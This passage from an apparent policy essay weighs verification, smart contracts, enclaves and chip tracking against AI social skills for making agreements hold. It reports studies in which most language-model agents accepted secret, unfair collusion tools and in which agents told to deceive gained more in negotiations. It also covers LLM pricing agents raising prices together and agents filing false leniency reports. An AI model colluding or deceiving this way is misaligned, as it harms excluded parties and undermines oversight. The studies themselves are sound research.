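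Nobody outside the games could lose anything, so a cartel would have scored as well as an honest partnership. Both papers warn about collusion, which the next section's experiments test more directly by offering models secret channels. The models also played for points. A company with millions of dollars at stake would have more reason to look for loopholes, and would probably use an agent built for the purpose instead of a general model with a short prompt.

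The results showed differences in ability, but the study was not designed to test whether a strong agent could deliberately exploit a weak one. Tewolde listed this as a question for current work, along with deceptive opponents and harm to third parties.

Tewolde also proposed "mechanism cards", modelled on the model cards in which AI companies describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it fails. A mechanism card would set out what infrastructure a tool needs, what its designers have proved about it, which version they tested, how well it worked and what safety failures they saw. Designers considering the tool could then check whether it suits their setting. The cards would be more useful if they also reported the worst result for any participant, since Claude's loss in the public goods game does not show in the average of 0.801. A card for similarity scores would need to include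 a warning that some models trust a score produced by tossing coins.

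## Harm to people outside the agreement

Unlike most real agreements, the games that tested language models' use of these tools had no bystanders. Participants in price-fixing rings, vote-buying schemes, coups and pacts to shut a competitor out of a market must trust one another without a court to enforce their agreement. Each has to worry that another will cheat or inform. Structural tools can remove much of that worry without deceiving their users. For instance, an officer who sounds out colleagues about a coup risks arrest, but a private computation could tell the officers only whether enough of them would join.

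### A cartel that cannot cheat

Suppose two firms make the same chemical at no cost, and the price per tonne is $120 minus $1 for every thousand tonnes of their combined output. The table shows the results for one season.

| | Output of A and B (thousand tonnes) | Price | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 40 and 40 | $40 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| **Cartel** | 30 and 30 | $60 | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
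| **A cheats** | 45 and 30 | $45 | $2.025 million | $1.35 million |

Together, the firms make $400,000 more a season as a cartel than they would by competing. The cartel costs their customers $1.4 million, through higher prices and purchases they give up.

Cartels often break down because members cheat. Here A can gain $225,000 in a season by exceeding its limit, and no court will enforce a price-fixing contract. B's only threat is to return to competition, which would cost A $200,000 in every later season. If B notices the cheating after one season, the threat deters A only if A values a dollar earned next season at 53 cents or more today. If B needs two seasons to notice, that threshold rises to 73 cents.

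Now suppose meters verify each firm's output, and each firm puts $300,000 into a smart contract that confiscates the deposit of any firm that produces more than 30,000 tonnes. A firm that cheats earns $1.725 million after losing its deposit, less than the $1.8 million it earns by keeping to the limit. The cartel therefore holds even if neither firm cares about the future, and both firms have been honest with each other throughout.

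### Does better information help cartels?

Economists disagree about whether better market data helps cartels or breaks them. *Reduced Demand Uncertainty and the Sustainability of Collusion* (O'Connor and Wilson, 2019) models two firms that cannot see each other's prices. Two independent shocks can each reduce demand, and if both strike, neither firm sells anything. A firm with no sales can't tell whether both shocks struck or its rival cut prices, so the cartel responds to either with a temporary price war. If each shock has a 20% chance, the shocks alone will trigger a price war after 4% of normal periods.

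Suppose software can predict one of the shocks. Whenever it rules that shock out, a firm with no sales knows that its rival cheated, which helps the cartel. But firms can also use the forecast to choose when to cheat. As an illustration, suppose the cartel earns 100 with no shock and 40 with one. Undercutting captures the rival's half, which is worth 38.4 on average without a forecast and 44 when the software has ruled out one shock. O'Connor and Wilson found that either effect can outweigh the other, depending on the market. Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2024), in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, likewise argued that better forecasts may undermine collusion and that fears about pricing algorithms may be overblown.

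That reassurance assumes the firms see the whole forecast. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies a shared algorithm that maximises a cartel's profit by choosing what to reveal to its members. In the model, the cheapest seller takes the whole market, so members are most tempted to undercut when demand is high. The algorithm therefore tells them the level of demand when it is below some cutoff, and otherwise tells them only that it is above the cutoff.

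Suppose two sellers can sell 10 − p units in a slack month and 20 − p in a busy one, where p is the price, and the two kinds of month are equally common. Each seller values profit next month at 55% of the same profit this month. If they know which kind of month it is, the cartel can charge $5 in slack months but only about $2.21 in busy ones, because at any higher price one seller would undercut the other. If the algorithm hides the kind of month, it can recommend $7.50 every time and neither seller will undercut. Customers then pay more in slack months than a monopolist who knew demand would charge. Withholding information from a tool's users can therefore raise their profits and harm everyone else.

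### Shared pricing software in the courts

Sugaya and Wolitzky were thinking of RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in 2024 for using rival landlords' confidential data. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage and its clients described the software's effect on rents as "a rising tide" raising all ships.

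The settlement bars RealPage, with narrow exceptions, from using competing landlords' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and a monitor will check compliance for three years.

A similar case involved Agri Stats, which gave meat processors detailed reports on one another. Under the settlement published in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the company must stop sharing sales reports among processors, ensure its information is at least 45 days old on average, and offer most of that information for sale to the public. Like the slower detection in the chemical example, older data lets a cheat profit for longer before the others respond. But 45 days is a short delay, and the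 American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) called the settlement "a slap on the wrist".

Using the same software as a competitor is not enough to break US federal law. In August 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against hotels that shared a pricing program. The law firm Steptoe says the case failed because the program relied heavily on public data and the hotels were free to ignore its advice. California went further that October and banned agreements to use a "common pricing algorithm". According to Davis Polk's *New Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing Enacted New York and California*, the term covers any software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price.

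These rules may miss AI agents that raise prices without any shared tool. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Seemingly harmless phrases in the agents' instructions changed how high the prices went.

### Paying for votes and crimes

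A secret ballot discourages vote-buying because sellers cannot prove how they voted. Verification removes that protection, and binding payments can make votes very cheap. Suppose a measure would cost each of 1,000 voters $100 and bring its sponsor $60,000. The sponsor commits to pay everyone who votes yes $110 if their vote is decisive and $1 if it is not. A decisive voter gains $10 by voting yes, and any other voter gains $1, so everyone votes yes. Because the vote is unanimous, no single vote is decisive, and the sponsor pays only $1,000 for a result that costs the voters $100,000. Each voter gains by accepting the offer, but each sale harms the other 999. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó analysed offers of this kind in 2007.

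In 2018 Philip Daian and colleagues described how secure enclaves could automate vote-buying in blockchain organisations. An enclave would control the seller's voting key, cast the vote and release the payment, and outsiders would not learn how many votes the buyer had bought.

Sarenche, Tas and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism*, found a related weakness in how Ethereum orders its transactions. Every 12 seconds a new leader proposes a block of transactions, and a committee votes for the newest block. Voters earn part of their reward only if the next leader includes their votes. The next leader can therefore commit to including only votes that reject the current block. If voters comply, that leader can replace the block and take the trading profits the previous leader would have earned. They estimated the gain at about €170 per block, or 56% more than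 the usual reward. They proposed that the next committee, instead of the next leader, certify which votes arrived on time, which would make blocks only about 14% larger.

Smart contracts could also help people hire criminals, who may otherwise take the money and do nothing. In 2016, Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi showed how a contract could pay for stolen secrets, or for a physical crime once news reports matched details the criminal had committed to in advance. A contract for a physical crime relies on outside reports, so the police and news organisations have some chance to disrupt it.

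### Would AI agents accept an unfair tool?

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered language models a secret advantage over the other players in two four-player games. One was a bluffing card game, and in the other, players gathered apples and had to keep a shared river clean. The advantage was either a private channel to one partner or strategic hints for both partners. The researchers told the models that it was secret and unfair to the other players, and both partners had to agree before they got it.

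Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording. Raising ethical concerns in the offer cut acceptance among the larger models to between 0% and 16%, but someone recruiting a partner for a cartel would have no reason to raise them.

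The consent rule sometimes protected the other players. GPT-4.1 usually invited Claude to share the hints, but Claude refused so often that only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an active alliance.

In the card game, allies with a secret channel challenged 31% of claims, down from 98%, and their scores rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. About 74% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. Nothing enforced these promises, so the agents colluded successfully without a commitment device. The evidence is limited because only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters played the full games, and accepting help in a bluffing game is very different from fixing prices. Still, if a model refuses a tool labelled unfair, a developer can't conclude that it would refuse the same tool without the label.

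### Informers, auditors and published terms

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the ways people fight collusion into five groups: penalties, leniency for informers, monitoring, market design and governance. It proposes AI versions of each.

Leniency programs give cartel members a reason to turn on one another by sparing the first to confess from fines. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. A smart contract could weaken this incentive. Suppose a member expects to make another $0.5 million from a cartel but faces a 20% chance of a $5 million fine. Staying silent costs it $0.5 million on average and confessing costs it nothing, so confessing is better. If the members also put $2 million each into a contract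 that destroys the deposits once an investigation becomes public, confessing costs $2 million, while staying silent costs only $0.9 million on average. The authorities would then have to offer a reward of more than $1.1 million to make confessing the better choice.

AI agents cause further problems for leniency. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. A developer could also replace a punished agent with a slightly altered copy with a clean record.

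Outside auditors need records to examine. The US government can inspect RealPage's documents and interview its staff, but an enclave that deletes its sessions leaves auditors nothing to inspect. Regulators could require operators of confidential tools to keep encrypted records that only a court can open. Plotters would then look for a tool without such records, and honest users would have to trust whoever held the keys.

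Publishing an agreement's terms would expose a cartel's output limits, but publishing current prices could help its members check whether the others are complying. Idowu and colleagues cite a case in which the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future prices. Regulators can expose cartels without helping them by requiring companies to publish the terms at once and the figures only after a delay or as totals. *Too Noisy to Collude?* (2025) proposes adding random noise to pooled data, so that firms still get useful price advice but find it harder to coordinate.

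Governments could also limit who may use confidential tools, for example by barring competitors from pooling current data. But AI companies that wanted to verify a joint slowdown might have to share that kind of data. If governments allowed exemptions, someone would have to decide which agreements deserve one.

Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem. Monitors may see agents charge the same price and be unable to tell whether they colluded or learned from similar data. Even if monitors can prove an agreement, they still have to determine whether it is harmful. In the chemical example, the cartel cuts output by 20,000 tonnes and costs customers $1.4 million, or $70 for each tonne not produced. If each tonne also did more than $70 of damage to people living nearby, outsiders as a group would gain from the cartel.

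### Can outsiders organise too?

Customers can also use structural tools. Suppose the cartel costs 100,000 customers $14 each, or $1.4 million in total, and a lawsuit that would stop it costs $500,000. No single customer would pay that much to save $14. A smart contract could collect $10 from each of 50,000 customers and return the money if too few pledged, so nobody would risk paying for a suit that never happened.

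Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups still have the advantage. Each chemical firm gains $200,000 a season from the cartel and has only one partner to recruit, while each customer has $14 at stake and would prefer that others pay to oppose it. In 1998 Alexander Tabarrok proposed that if a pledge drive fails, the organiser should pay a bonus to everyone who pledged. This encourages people to join even when they doubt that others will, but they still have to hear about the drive and decide that $14 is worth their attention. AI agents that handled such offers for their users could reduce this effort, but customers can't organise against a cartel they don't know about.

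The tools may also help large groups of firms collude. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, n firms can sustain a cartel only if each values next period's profit at least (n − 1)/n as much as this period's. This threshold is 50% for two firms and 90% for ten. A verified, automatic fine as large as the gain from undercutting removes the requirement for any number of firms, so customers lose the protection that having many competitors gave them.

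Outsiders sometimes organise successfully. Sarenche and colleagues found that Ethereum's voters can defeat the basic attack if enough of them refuse together, although an attacker who controls several leaders can overcome their refusal. Renters used an older tool, the class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court had approved settlements with RealPage and the landlords it served. Renters filed the first suits in late 2022 and waited almost four years. They also relied on a court whose authority the landlords could not refuse.

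## Hardware, institutions and adoption as the limiting factors

The renters who sued RealPage had good evidence but still had to wait for a court. Most structural tools also depend on something that is not yet in place. Some need AI systems that are more reliable or harder to fool, and some need chips that do not exist yet. Others need a law, an inspectorate or a treaty. A few already work but have hardly any users.

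| Tool | Main obstacle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Posted prices, private comparisons of limits | Willingness | They already run on ordinary computers |
| Location checks on exported chips | Law, willingness | The software exists, but few owners have to use it |
| Chips that sign a record of their work | Hardware | An owner can break the security of current chips |
| Enclaves shared by rivals, programs that read each other's code | Hardware | Both need proof of which program is running |
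| Smart contracts between rivals | Institutions | Someone must report outside facts and hold the keys |
| AI arbiters | AI capability, law | Liars can rehearse, and courts may not enforce the awards |
| Confidential AI auditors | AI capability, willingness | They must resist skilled cheats, and few customers would pay |
| Treaty inspections | Institutions, willingness | Governments take years to agree on them |

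### Chips that report where they are

The simplest thing a chip can report is its location. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 km. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away. It could not appear to be in Singapore unless someone had extracted its secret key.

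Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check. According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), only pings and physical inspections met their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the researchers' simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. But Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reported that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not a registered data centre from a secret one in the same city.

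Something other than engineering seems to have held this tool back. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank IAPS, judged that a software-only version was feasible and would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a law on the subject, says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100.

That law is the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". One of the bill's sponsors, Bill Foster, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Nvidia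 did not respond to requests for comment. Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology works at global scale before the law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund called this a catch-22, since nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it.

Nvidia changed its position on 30 November 2026, after a national-security scandal involving its chief executive, Jensen Huang. It said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), but gave no start date. The software covers about 100,000 chips, or 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted.

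Three days later, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not passed it by early December. Getting this far took 19 months, longer than the year Avellar and Grunewald allowed to put such checks in place.

The bill also sets generous deadlines. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reviewed the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require basic security mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. For stronger mechanisms, the department has two years to finish an assessment and two more to issue a requirement, though it doesn't have to issue one. If Congress passes that text this month, the basic rules will be due by December 2027, and any stronger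 ones could arrive as late as the end of 2030.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also noticed that the department is allowed, but not required, to keep a register of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Such a register would do little about chips that smugglers have already moved. But it would help a future treaty by giving inspectors a list of chips sold abroad to start from when they look for hidden data centres.

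Building a chip that keeps a trustworthy record of its own work is much harder than building one that answers a ping. The chip's owner has physical access to it and can attack it for years, and the attack on server enclaves described earlier needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

### How long inspectorates take

Arms control suggests that institutions can be as slow as hardware. The international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley cites this as evidence that rivals can do the technical work before they reach a political agreement. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, and its network now has about 300 sensor stations. It is still not in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

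The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker points out that international inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. Each step set a precedent and let governments learn in a less sensitive setting how burdensome inspections would be. Governments have not yet taken a first step of this kind for AI.

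Tested verification methods also do not keep an agreement alive on their own. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Both countries still had the satellites, trained inspectors and agreed procedures, but they were no longer willing to use them together.

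Such work can begin before relations improve. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) pointed out that Washington and Moscow signed the INF missile treaty in 1987, when relations were tense and the Soviet Union was already violating earlier agreements. They also described joint experiments in which the two countries learned what their instruments could detect about nuclear tests, and changed their minds about how much information they needed. Testing a tool together can therefore make governments more willing to adopt it.

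Research on how to evade verification can give opponents of an agreement arguments against it. A country can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. How well this works depends on the geology, the construction and what other traces the test leaves. During the test-ban debates, opponents assumed the conditions most favorable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way. Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training. He proposes that the parties agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, then disclose who funds the tests and have independent teams repeat them. These steps would not end the argument, but they would make it harder to reopen from scratch whenever a deal came close.

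### Awards that courts enforce and records that auditors may read

An AI arbiter's decision has little effect if the loser can ignore it. Forethought suggests that courts could recognise the decision, or that the contract could enforce itself, for instance by releasing money from escrow. Self-enforcement works only for assets that the parties have already handed over, so it could pay out a deposit but could not make a company open a data centre.

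Courts may not recognize an AI arbiter's decisions. Courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards under the New York Convention of 1958, whose drafters had human arbitrators in mind, and French law lets only a natural person arbitrate domestic cases. Forethought is unsure how serious this obstacle is. Contracts that name an AI arbiter may already be valid, but parties will hesitate to rely on them until a court has ruled on one.

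A human could review and sign each award, but that would remove much of the benefit. Suppose an AI decision costs $5 and a human decision $400. If the losing party asks for a human decision in 5% of cases, the average cost is $5 + 0.05 × $400 = $25, which is reasonable for a $300 dispute. If the law requires a human decision in every case, the cost is $405, more than the dispute is worth.

Auditors also need legal access to the records they check. Two companies that hire an AI auditor together can grant it access by contract, but a public watchdog usually cannot get continuous access to an institution's records that way. Forethought expects that this would take new legislation, which the institutions concerned may resist. It suggests starting with watchdogs that already have access. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US federal agencies, can read documents that an agency withholds from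 the public, so they could use AI to check whether the agency had good grounds for withholding them. Legislators might be more willing to widen access once such a system had a good track record.

### Who will pay

Forethought expects commercial demand to drive the adoption of AI negotiation, arbitration and matchmaking, because businesses will buy tools that get them deals faster or settle disputes more cheaply. The payment protocols that Coinbase and Google have released for AI agents fit this forecast. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt such tools later than businesses. It also thinks that confidential monitoring may not find enough paying customers, because it needs a large upfront investment and mostly benefits people other than its buyers.

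Suppose a confidential auditor for two AI companies would cost $50 million to develop. Each company would gain $20 million from the agreement it makes possible, and the public would gain $500 million from a safer pace of development. The companies would not pay for it, because their combined gain is only $40 million. A negotiation tool that cost the same to develop and saved 10,000 firms $20,000 each would create $200 million in value, less than half as much, but its developer could charge for it. Forethought concludes that monitoring needs money from governments or philanthropists. It also worries that wealthy parties will get the most from the commercial tools, since running them for a large group or a whole society could take a lot of expensive computation.

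Political pressure can sometimes take the place of customer demand, as chip tracking shows. No customer was paying Nvidia to report where its chips are, but the company announced its tracking requirement a few days before Huang was due to testify to the Senate.

### What faster AI could change

AI is speeding up some of the work, so Forethought's doubts about reliability and the slow history of arms control could both be poor guides. AI agents can search code for flaws at little cost, as the tests on smart contracts showed. Systems that write computer-checked proofs could also help show that a monitoring program reveals only the agreed answer. Forethought considered AI already reliable enough to compare an institution's records with its public statements, so long as people review the important discrepancies. Google has also used AI to lay out parts of several generations of its AI chips.

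So the obstacles the table lists under AI capability may shrink quickly, except where the AI has to withstand someone trying to fool it, because progress in AI helps that person too. A proof about a program assumes that the chip runs the program faithfully, so it gives no protection against a device attached to the memory.

Faster AI progress also makes rules obsolete sooner. Daley noted that models can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer when people use them, which involves no new training run that inspectors could detect. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate might limit something that no longer matters by then.

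### A five-year chip and a two-month program

Suppose an agreement needs secure chips and auditing software that takes two years to write. Suppose also that the chips take two years to design, manufacture and test, and that replacing most of the older ones takes another three. (Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years.) Now suppose AI cuts the software work to two months.

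| | Slow software | Fast software |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditing software** | 24 months | 2 months |
| **Designing, making and testing the chip** | 24 months | 24 months |
| **Replacing older chips** | 36 months | 36 months |
| **Total, if the software work runs alongside** | 60 months | 60 months |
| **Total, if the software work starts afterwards** | 84 months | 62 months |

When the two jobs run side by side, finishing the software 22 months sooner does not bring the agreement forward. If AI also took ten months off the chip design, the total would fall to 50 months, most of it spent waiting for old chips to go out of use.

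Growth in computing power shortens the wait for secure chips to replace older ones, but less than it seems to. If the world's computing power doubles every year, the older chips will supply only an eighth of it three years after the secure ones arrive. Those older chips will still work, however, and a cheat would choose them. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need only 0.05% of the frontier AI chips in use today. The parties would have to register or destroy the old chips as well as install new ones.

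Network taps like those Cankaya and colleagues designed would avoid some of the delay because they sit outside the chip and work with the chips already in data centres. The parties could install them as soon as they were built and tested. This is a good reason to develop the taps first, even if signed records from the chips would eventually give a more direct view.

### What this means for starting early

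Secure chips take five years to develop, so if a political opening comes three years from now, chips that engineers start today will be two years late. If engineers wait for the opening before they start, the chips will be five years late, and the opening may not last that long. The software would be ready in either case. The work with the longest lead time should therefore start first, although businesses have the least reason to fund it.

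*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this reasoning furthest. It proposes that governments build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development, before they agree to use it. The institute favours an eventual halt but argues that the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help governments that only want protection from terrorism or international instability. A government that opposes a halt might still see the switch as a step towards one and refuse to build it.

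Baker proposes a more modest approach, in which governments would set up a limited inspection system now, with gaps they could close quickly if they chose to, while researchers developed ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Daley wants joint tests to begin at once, in short cycles and unofficially if necessary, because an AI agreement cannot wait two decades as the test ban did. Forethought suggests running AI arbitration alongside human arbitration, with only the human decision binding, so that people can compare the two before trusting AI with their money.

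Starting early can also lock in the wrong mechanism. A chip built to enforce this year's limit on training might be useless against the methods used in 2031, and everyone would already have paid for it. It is safer to begin with a register of chips and a right of entry for inspectors, since almost any later agreement would need both.

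## Should development favour structural tools over social skills?

Money and engineers are limited, so funders have to choose whether to advance tools such as a chip register first, or AI mediators, negotiators and arbiters. Most discussion of such choices uses the idea of differential development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones.

### Changing the order of inventions

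Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach could be fatal if the technology is destructive enough. Governments and funders have more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. Vaccines and pathogen sensors, for example, should arrive before biological weapons spread. By this standard, an advance that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral, unless a responsible country makes it.

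Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, took clean energy as their model because it reduces the harm from fossil fuels without a ban. They described three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, defensive technologies protect people from it without changing it, and substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, counts trustworthy verification as a safety technology. Under the same scheme, an escrow from which a fraudster cannot get money by persuasion is a defensive technology, and a posted price is a substitute for a persuasive negotiator.

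Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, added a political argument to the idea in 2023 under the name "defensive acceleration". In passages quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), he objected to plans that give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope that it acts wisely. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that the good side is in charge. Many structural tools fit this description well because they are meant for parties who expect the worst of each other.

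The objection Buterin found most compelling was that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, building defences will take too long, and governments must also slow the dangerous work. In case liability laws proved too weak for this, Buterin suggested industrial AI chips that stop running unless three international bodies sign a weekly permission. One set of signatures would cover every chip, so no country could keep its own running while the others stopped. This chip control is also a structural tool, so slowing the dangerous work may depend on having developed such tools early.

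### What the strategy needs

Suppose AI agents become able to talk most negotiators into bad deals in 2029, and tools that protect negotiators are ready in 2032. A grant that brings the tools forward by two years shortens the dangerous period from three years to one. If the same research also brings the persuasive agents forward by two years, the dangerous period still lasts three years but starts in 2027. Differential development therefore works only on technologies that can advance separately.

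Many structural tools meet this condition. Research on network taps, for example, does not teach a model to persuade. Social skills are harder to separate from one another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way to classify AI's abilities, lists cooperation, negotiation and persuasion together under social cognition. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests that limiting a model's theory of mind may not make it less manipulative. It found that a causal understanding of other minds matters less for persuasion as the setting becomes more natural. AI arbiters and auditors are a mixed case, because they have to judge whether people are telling the truth.

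Funders also have to predict how a technology will be used. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers then used it to build a stealth bomber. Sandberg concluded that prediction is easier when a technology acts directly on the problem and harder when it has many uses. A secure enclave can run almost any program, including a cartel's, so its effects are harder to predict than those of the sensor that checked missiles leaving a factory, which had one obvious use.

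Influence over timing is the easiest condition to meet for neglected tools. One willing funder can start a project even if every other funder misjudges it, and Sandberg considers unglamorous work a good sign. But one overconfident funder can also start a harmful project. Developing a tool early does not guarantee that it will be used. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. The military resented the locks, adopted them slowly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

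### How the tools compare

The table gives a judgement, based on the evidence in earlier sections, of whether each tool makes a misuse easier or harder. "Depends" means that some versions of the tool help the misuse and others do not.

| Tool | Deception | Persuasion against the target's interest | Coercion | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Harder | Depends | Depends | Easier |
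| **Transparency** | Depends | Harder | Easier | Depends |
| **Private computation** | Depends | Depends | Harder | Easier |
| **Posted prices and truthful auctions** | Harder | Little change | Little change | Depends |
| **Commitments one party can make alone** | Harder | Easier | Easier | Easier |
| **Commitments both parties must sign** | Harder | Little change | Slightly easier | Easier |
| **Escrow by smart contract** | Harder | Little change | Depends | Easier |
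| **Programs that read each other's code** | Harder | Depends | Easier | Easier |
| **AI social skill** | Easier | Easier | Easier | Easier |

The entries under deception assume that the tools work. Forged evidence, a broken enclave or a stolen key can make deception easier rather than harder, because people who trust the tool are less careful.

The last row describes a party with more social skill than its target. If both sides had equally good AI advisers, the target's adviser might expose the other side's tricks. But manipulation may be easier to train than resistance to it. Developers can reward a system whenever its target complies, but to teach a system when to refuse, they need a reliable judgement about what is true or good for the person it advises.

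Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, measured what current models gain by influencing each other. In one test, two AI agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told one agent to negotiate fairly in some runs and to use persuasion, deception or coercion in others. By "persuasion" they meant arguments and framing without lies or threats, a broader meaning than the economists'. Deception raised the agent's average result by almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Persuasion and coercion gained it little overall because more negotiations broke down. In other tests, where one agent had to approve another's request, deception again had the largest effect.

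These results show what models can do when told to, but provide little evidence of what they do unprompted. They are still a reason to favour structural tools, which do the most to reduce the gain from lying. For example, if an agent lies about when its user is free, the other agent could ask for a private comparison of calendars that the calendar provider has signed, and being more eloquent would not help the liar.

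### The case for putting structural tools first

Mediation works best when the parties trust the mediator, but rival states may not trust anyone. They can still compare warheads with a test that relies on physics and random choice. Tools that don't require a trusted mediator matter for AI agreements because the parties that most need a deal also have the most reason to suspect each other.

Structural tools are also safer if AI systems have bad goals. A model that gets better at reading people becomes a more dangerous mediator, but it still cannot change a posted price by talking. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a misaligned system would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others, and advises great care in advancing such abilities until researchers are confident they can align AI. This protection is incomplete, since the same model might find flaws in contract code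 or trick the people who hold the keys.

The most practical argument for favouring structural tools is that the market is less likely to fund them. AI companies already have commercial reasons to improve their models' conversation and negotiation, but monitoring has few paying customers, and Nielsen notes that markets often supply too little safety and security. If companies spent $1 billion a year on social skills and everyone together spent $10 million on verification, another $10 million would increase spending on social skills by 1% or double spending on verification. Doubling the verification budget would not double progress, but it would probably achieve much more than a 1% increase in spending on social skills.

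### What structural tools cannot do alone

This case is weakest in the collusion column. Most structural tools help cartels about as much as they help honest partners, so they have no clear advantage over social skills there. One-sided commitments also make threats more effective. Faster progress on these would fail Bostrom's test, or at best be neutral.

People using structural tools still have to do much of the work of reaching agreement. Whoever designs a fixed price needs some idea of what the item is worth to each side. A contract can hold neighbours to a plan for shared land, but somebody has to find a plan they can accept. Forethought describes an AI facilitator that would privately interview between 3 and 300 people, map where they agree and disagree, and revise a proposal until they could all accept it. It says an earlier system, the 2024 Habermas Machine, did a version of this that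 participants found valuable. Forethought also describes a system that would search for people who have never met but could gain from dealing with each other.

Finding a deal and making it hold are complements. If a deal would be worth 100, the parties find it with probability f, and it holds with probability h, its expected value is 100 × f × h. If AI companies have an 80% chance of finding acceptable terms for a slowdown but only a 10% chance of making them hold, the expected value is 8. Better verification that raises h to 20% doubles this to 16, while better mediation that raises f to 90% increases it only to 9. For neighbours with a reliable court but no plan, the figures might be reversed, and better mediation would help more.

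The AI companies' situation looks more like the first case. Their leaders have endorsed a slower pace, and they most need a way to check and enforce one. But the companies could still struggle to agree on detailed terms, and anyone who had worked only on enforcement would then have no agreement to enforce.

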